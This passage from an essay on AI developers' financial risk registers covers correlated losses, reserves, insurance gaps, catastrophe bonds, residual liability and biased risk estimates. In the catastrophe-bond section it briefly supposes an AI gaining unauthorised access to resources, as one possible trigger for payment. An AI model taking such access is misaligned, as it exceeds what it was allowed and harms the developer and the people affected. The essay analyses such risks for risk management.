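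The three-step scale is more useful. Before asking about any pair of events, the team could define "no link", "moderate link" and "strong link". For example, once the first event has happened, the second could be as likely as usual, three times as likely or five times as likely. Experts would then choose a step for each pair. Five people who can't agree whether a probability is 30% or 60% may well agree that the link is at least moderate, and nobody can lower the result by arguing for a slightly smaller number.

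Regulators have not set anything like this for AI, and the EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose how to combine their risks. The 42 banks had similar freedom, though more requirements, and the number of categories they used ranged from one to more than 3,000. If the AI Office wants to compare developers' overall risk, it will probably have to set some of the assumptions itself.

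## Testing the result and using it to decide

Since regulators have not fixed the assumptions, a developer has to test its own. In the example network, the chance of losing $35 billion or more in a year is 1.9%, but the answers used to estimate it are also consistent with 0.5% or 3.1%. The risk team therefore needs to find out which decisions would change within that range.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

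Some limits follow from the register alone, such as the range from zero to 5% for a $35 billion year. The upper limit is the probability of the rarest event. The lower limit is the sum of the events' probabilities minus 100% for every event after the first, or zero if that is negative:

max(0, 10% + 20% + 5% − 200%) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(10%, 20%, 5%)

The chance that at least one of several events happens also has a lower limit, the largest of their probabilities, and an upper limit, their sum. These two rules give limits for the whole risk curve.

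| Total loss of at least | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance | Chance in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4bn | 20% | 45% | 29.1% |
| $10bn | 20% | 25% | 21.5% |
| $20bn | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $30bn | 0% | 5% | 3.5% |
| $35bn | 0% | 5% | 1.9% |
| $39bn | 0% | 5% | 1.5% |

A developer that wants to know how often it will lose $10 billion or more hardly needs a model of dependence. It can also use the limits to find mistakes, since a spreadsheet that gives a 6% chance of losing $35 billion in a year must contain an error. If a decision would be the same at both limits, the developer can make it without a more precise estimate. Directors who would accept a 5% chance of losing $35 billion can therefore decide now, but those who would accept only 1% need a better estimate.

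One reliable extra fact can narrow the limits. If the team is confident that a judgment and a customer loss coincide in no more than 3.8% of years, the highest possible chance of a $35 billion year falls from 5% to 3.8%, whatever investors do.

### Which response saves the most

Suppose the developer can afford to halve the probability of one event. In the separate list, halving the chance of an incident saves half of its $0.4 billion expected loss, or $0.2 billion a year. In the network, fewer incidents also mean fewer of the events that follow:

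- Incident: from 10% to 5%, saving $0.20 billion
- Judgment: from 10% to 7.8%, saving $0.11 billion
- Customer loss: from 20% to 17.8%, saving $0.22 billion
- Funding failure: from 5% to 4.15%, saving $0.17 billion

The total is $0.70 billion, 3.5 times the figure from the separate list. The chance of losing $35 billion or more falls from 1.9% to 1.2%. The same calculation can be done for each of the other three events by halving every entry in its table.

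| Event halved | Saved per year, separate list | Saved per year, network | Chance of losing $35bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | $0.20bn | $0.70bn | 1.2% |
| Judgment | $0.25bn | $0.46bn | 0.9% |
| Customer loss | $1.00bn | $1.29bn | 0.9% |
| Funding failure | $0.50bn | $0.50bn | 0.9% |

Preventing incidents moves from last place to second. It still does the least to prevent a $35 billion year, because about a fifth of those years have no incident, while all of them require the other three events. A developer concerned mainly with survival could reasonably choose differently from one that wants to lower its average costs.

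The cost of each response matters as much as the saving. A testing programme that halved the chance of an incident and cost $0.4 billion a year would save $0.2 billion a year according to the separate list, but $0.7 billion according to the network.

### Varying one entry at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Here the conclusion is that preventing incidents ranks second. The team varies one entry in the network's tables and adjusts the others only as much as needed to keep the register's marginal probabilities unchanged. The first range below is the lawyers' interval, and the other three are invented.

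| Entry | Range | Saved by halving incidents | Rank among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, given incident | 16% to 84% | $0.51bn to $0.90bn | Second |
| Customer loss, given incident | 30% to 90% | $0.46bn to $0.95bn | Third, then second |
| Funding failure, after both | 20% to 70% | $0.61bn to $0.77bn | Second |
| Funding failure, after one | 5% to 13% | $0.68bn to $0.72bn | Second |

Preventing customer loss ranks first throughout, so the team can recommend it with some confidence. Preventing incidents falls to third place only if customers leave after fewer than about 35% of incidents. The team should therefore question the sales staff further before deciding on the testing programme, even though investors' reactions have more effect on the chance of a $35 billion year.

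Changing one entry at a time can make a result look more reliable than it is. The $0.4 billion programme saves more than it costs in every row of the table, but if the first three entries are all at the low end of their ranges, it saves only $0.29 billion and preventing incidents drops back to last place. That could easily happen if the experts all tend to exaggerate what follows an incident, so the team should also run the network once with all the low answers and once with all the high ones.

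### Working backwards from insolvency

A reverse stress test starts with the company's failure and looks for the combinations of events that would cause it. British regulators began requiring large banks to run these tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose the example developer runs out of money if it loses more than $28 billion in a year. Five of the sixteen combinations cost more than that. Four include both customer loss and funding failure, which together cost $30 billion even without the other risks. The fifth is an incident, a judgment and a funding failure, which together cost $29 billion. In the network, any one of these five combinations happens in 3.7% of years, compared with 1.0% if the risks are independent.

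All five include funding failure, and the other three events together cost only $19 billion. A developer that raised its money a year early would therefore survive every combination in the register. This conclusion doesn't depend on any conditional probability, so it is more reliable than most of the network's results.

The team should then ask what else could exhaust $28 billion. A government order to withdraw the company's main model might do so without any of the four listed events, as might a computing supplier suddenly demanding payment in advance. The answer would be different at a richer company. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still has most of the money it has raised. A single judgment is unlikely to use that up, so a reverse stress test there would probably look at several years of weak sales combined with fixed payments for computing, which a one-year register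 can't represent.

### Several models side by side

Varying the numbers doesn't test the structure of the network, but the team can test it by using several models to answer the same questions. The reserve in the table below is the smallest sum that annual losses would exceed in no more than 2% of years, a limit chosen for illustration.

| Model | Chance of losing $35bn or more | Reserve needed | Saved by halving incidents |
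|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 0.1% | $20bn | $0.2bn |
| Network with only the arrows from incident | 0.2% | $20bn | $0.5bn |
| Network with only the arrows into funding failure | 1.0% | $30bn | $0.2bn |
| Common factor, hidden correlation 0.6 | 1.9% | $34bn | $0.2bn |
| Full network | 1.9% | $34bn | $0.7bn |

The common factor gives the same reserve as the full network because the reserve depends mainly on whether customer loss and funding failure tend to happen together. It gives only the same saving from prevention as the separate list, because that saving depends on whether incidents cause the other losses.

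If the team can't choose between models, it can give each a weight and average their probabilities. It should then work out the reserve from the averaged risk curve, rather than average the models' reserves. If the independent-risk model and the full network are equally likely to be right, the averaged curve gives the correct reserve, $30 billion. Averaging their separate reserves of $20 billion and $34 billion gives $27 billion. Losses would exceed that amount in 2.4% of years, which is over the limit.

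### Updating after an incident or a ruling

When an incident happens, the team sets it to "yes" in the model, which raises the chance of funding failure in the current year to about 20%. The team also has to revise the model's tables for later years, though these change more slowly.

The team can revise them by treating the experts' estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose the team decides that the lawyers' 50% is worth four past incidents, two of which ended in a judgment. If the next incident ends without a judgment, the count becomes two in five and the entry falls to 40%. If it ends with one, the count becomes three in five and the entry rises to 60%. With the marginal probabilities unchanged, the chance of a $35 billion year moves to 1.7% or 2.1%. When lawyers disagree as widely as the five in the example, their estimate perhaps deserves the weight of only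 two or three cases, so each new case would move the entry further.

A court ruling can make the number of earlier incidents a poor guide to later ones. If an appeals court held developers liable for harm that users cause with their models, for example, the lawyers would have to estimate the register entry again.

Software could in principle update part of the register continually. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a model that watches a deployed AI system and repeats four steps:

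1. Predict how the system will behave next.
2. Measure how far its actual behaviour departs from the prediction.
3. Infer whether the system's data, its hardware or the AI model itself best explains the difference.
4. Adjust the risk estimates for those three components.

CENTRY can then restrict the system's use of a component whose estimated risk has grown. It also separates fast changes in behaviour from slow changes in the underlying risk, much as a risk team should separate this year's events from its tables.

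At best, CENTRY could supply the probability of an incident. It doesn't cover lawsuits, customers or investors, and it estimates average harm, not the tail. Banerjee and Raju also treat the total risk as roughly the sum of the three components' risks and include any interaction between components in those three figures, so the result doesn't show how the components depend on each other. They support CENTRY with proofs that hold under stated assumptions and with an illustrative example, not with a trial on a frontier model.

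### Holding cash

The simplest protection against a year with $35 billion in losses is a cash reserve. To stay within the 2% limit, the developer needs a reserve $14 billion larger under the full network than under the assumption of independence. Halving the chance of an incident lowers the required reserve from $34 billion to $30 billion, a benefit of the testing programme that the expected loss doesn't include.

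The team should count only money that will still be available in a bad year, because dependence between the losses and the resources for paying them can do as much damage as dependence among the losses. If a bank can cancel a loan facility after a large judgment, the facility may disappear in the years when the developer needs it. Shares in other AI companies are also unreliable, because their prices could fall after a serious incident anywhere in the industry.

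### What insurance would be worth, and what is on sale

An insurer that covered the example's $5 billion judgment in full would pay out $0.5 billion a year on average, whether or not the risks were dependent. But the cover is more useful to a developer whose risks are dependent, because more of the payments would arrive in years when the developer had also lost its customers and its funding (19% in the network, compared with 1% under independence).

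Insurance could also weaken the link between a judgment and a funding failure. If investors fear a judgment only because it uses up cash, a judgment that an insurer pays might not worry them. In the most favourable case, where the link disappears, funding would fail in 2.9% of years instead of 5%. That would save another $0.4 billion a year and cut the chance that all three events coincide to 0.4%. The policy would then be worth almost twice its average payout.

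Nobody seems to sell cover on that scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks by late 2025. PYMNTS reports that another person told the Financial Times the figure was "significantly lower". Either sum would pay only a small part of a $5 billion judgment. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive keeps the money separate but doesn't pass the risk to anyone else.

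Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion that the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had sued it over copyright, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

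The market had grown little by October 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offered cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that no such cover exists.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, based on what airlines and nuclear operators have obtained. Trout works for an AI insurer and has an interest in the market's growth, but still expects existing policies to exclude many catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure. A risk team that enters "insured" in the response column should check the policy's exclusions and its limit for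 a single claim, because the register may otherwise show losses as covered when the policy excludes them.

### Why insurers fear losses that strike many clients at once

Insurers face the developer's problem on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 client companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so a modest reserve is enough. If instead all the clients use the same AI model and claim only when that model fails, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

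*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies six conditions for insurability to AI, one of which is that losses are independent of each other. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements about their cover. It concludes that most of the difficulties resemble older ones, and that the only really new one is that many companies rely on a few AI models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a failure that set off thousands of claims at once (as reported in aicentral's *The coverage gap*).

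Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed by insurers for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. An insurer that files an exclusion can use it but doesn't have to. These policies mostly protect the developers' customers, but the exclusions could still affect a developer's register, because a customer whose own insurer refuses to pay for an AI error has more reason to sue the developer or stop buying from it.

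The shortage may ease. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks* (2026) points out that cyber insurance also began with little data and improved as incidents accumulated. More data would help insurers price individual failures, but claims from a shared failure would still be correlated. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who considers many operational errors and some liability claims insurable. Eling suggests that capital markets may have to share the risk of failures that affect many organisations at once.

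### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond passes the risk of a rare loss to investors. They pay money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and they receive high interest in return. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards its costs and the investors lose some or all of it. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and want that 2% back, plus four to six times as much again because nobody knows the true risk. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

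That is at most a tenth of the example's judgment, for five companies together. The 2% is close to the chance of a $35 billion year in the network, so a larger bond of $5 billion that paid out only in such years would cost the example developer $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion a year, for an average payout of about $0.1 billion. The testing programme would cost less and would save $0.7 billion a year, but it wouldn't provide cash in a bad year, so a developer might still want both.

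The event that triggers payment is hard to choose. AI Frontiers considers three kinds:

- A court award is accurate but can take years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set amount, allows fast payment but may not match the harm done.
- Total AI losses across the industry avoid arguments over who was responsible, but a developer's payout would no longer depend on its own losses.

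Dependence also affects the price. Hurricanes rarely move share prices much, which is why investors like hurricane bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares, so a bond investor who also held those shares would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though that adds to their costs.

Demand for comparable bonds has been uneven. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, nobody had issued a cyber catastrophe bond that year in the main market for institutional investors. *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (Singh) reports plans for bonds covering up to $1 billion at AI data centres, but mainly against natural disasters. Those bonds would protect a developer's buildings but would not cover its legal risks.

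### Harm beyond what the company can pay

A company can't lose more than it has, because if it can't pay its debts it goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose their investment but owe nothing further. The victims then bear the rest of the harm, as Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage, and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could cause more.

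Suppose an event with a 1% chance each year would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer responsible could pay at most $40 billion. Its register would show an expected loss of $0.4 billion a year, while the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. A precaution that halved the probability would save the developer $0.2 billion a year and society $0.5 billion. If the precaution cost $0.3 billion a year, the developer would have no reason to pay for it based on the register, although society would gain.

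Dependence between the risks widens the gap. If the example developer can pay $30 billion, a year with $35 billion of losses leaves $5 billion unpaid. That is as much as the whole judgment, and a bankruptcy court would usually pay secured lenders before people who had won damages. Unpaid losses average $0.17 billion a year in the network, compared with $0.01 billion if the risks are independent. Since the expected loss is $3.9 billion in both cases, shareholders bear slightly less of it in the network. Directors who cared only about the average cost to shareholders would therefore have a small reason to welcome dependence.

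Whether the limit matters depends on the company. Trout asked in 2025 which developers could pay $20 billion in damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused after such a judgment. The example's arrow from judgment to funding failure represents this risk. Anthropic's finances have since changed enough that it could now pay from cash.

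A developer can record the missing harm in a second, uncapped column for losses to everyone outside the company. The two columns need separate limits on acceptable risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss how to set such limits for harm to society and deliberately leave out a company's own legal and financial risks. Adding the columns together would hide which losses the company has a financial reason to prevent.

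### The incentive to report low estimates

A low risk estimate benefits the product team as well as finance staff and lawyers, because it lets the team release a model sooner. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk adds to the temptation to estimate low, because a project can proceed if its estimate is just below the limit. In the example, if the directors set a 2% limit on the chance of losing $35 billion in a year, a single lawyer who answered 80% instead of 50% would put the company over it.

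Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to check. The register should therefore show directors the range and assumptions behind each estimate, and directors should have to explain their decision whether the estimate is above or below the risk threshold. The weakness is that a company free to weigh other considerations can also talk itself into ignoring a high estimate.

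Outside assessment makes it harder for a developer to defend a low risk estimate. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, the interest on a developer's bond would include a surcharge based on an independent safety index, so an optimistic internal estimate would not lower what the developer pays. Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial stake in the others' honesty. The requirement would rule out a captive insurer owned by a single developer, because that developer would be setting its own premium.

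Friedman would go further and make the other developers pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Their shares would depend on measures such as computing power and revenue, which are harder to understate than a probability. But the scheme would also create a new dependence between developers, because a catastrophe at one would leave all the others with a bill, probably in a year when customers and investors were already leaving the industry. Each developer would need to add this liability to its register.

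Regulators could also make developers' estimates comparable. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests a yearly exercise for AI, modelled on the US terrorism insurance programme. If every developer had to estimate the consequences of the same specified incident, a regulator could question one whose figure was a tenth of the others', but would be less likely to notice if all the figures were too low.

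Some remedies could backfire. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some cases deny cover to a company's directors over a safety problem that had been reported internally, according to Hindustan Times. That would punish directors who ignored a warning, but also give directors a reason to discourage written warnings.

The risk team can at least keep its old estimates and compare them with what happened. Smaller events, such as lawsuits filed or contracts cancelled after a model's failure, happen often enough to show whether a department's estimates are always too low. The comparison works only if someone other than that department keeps the record.
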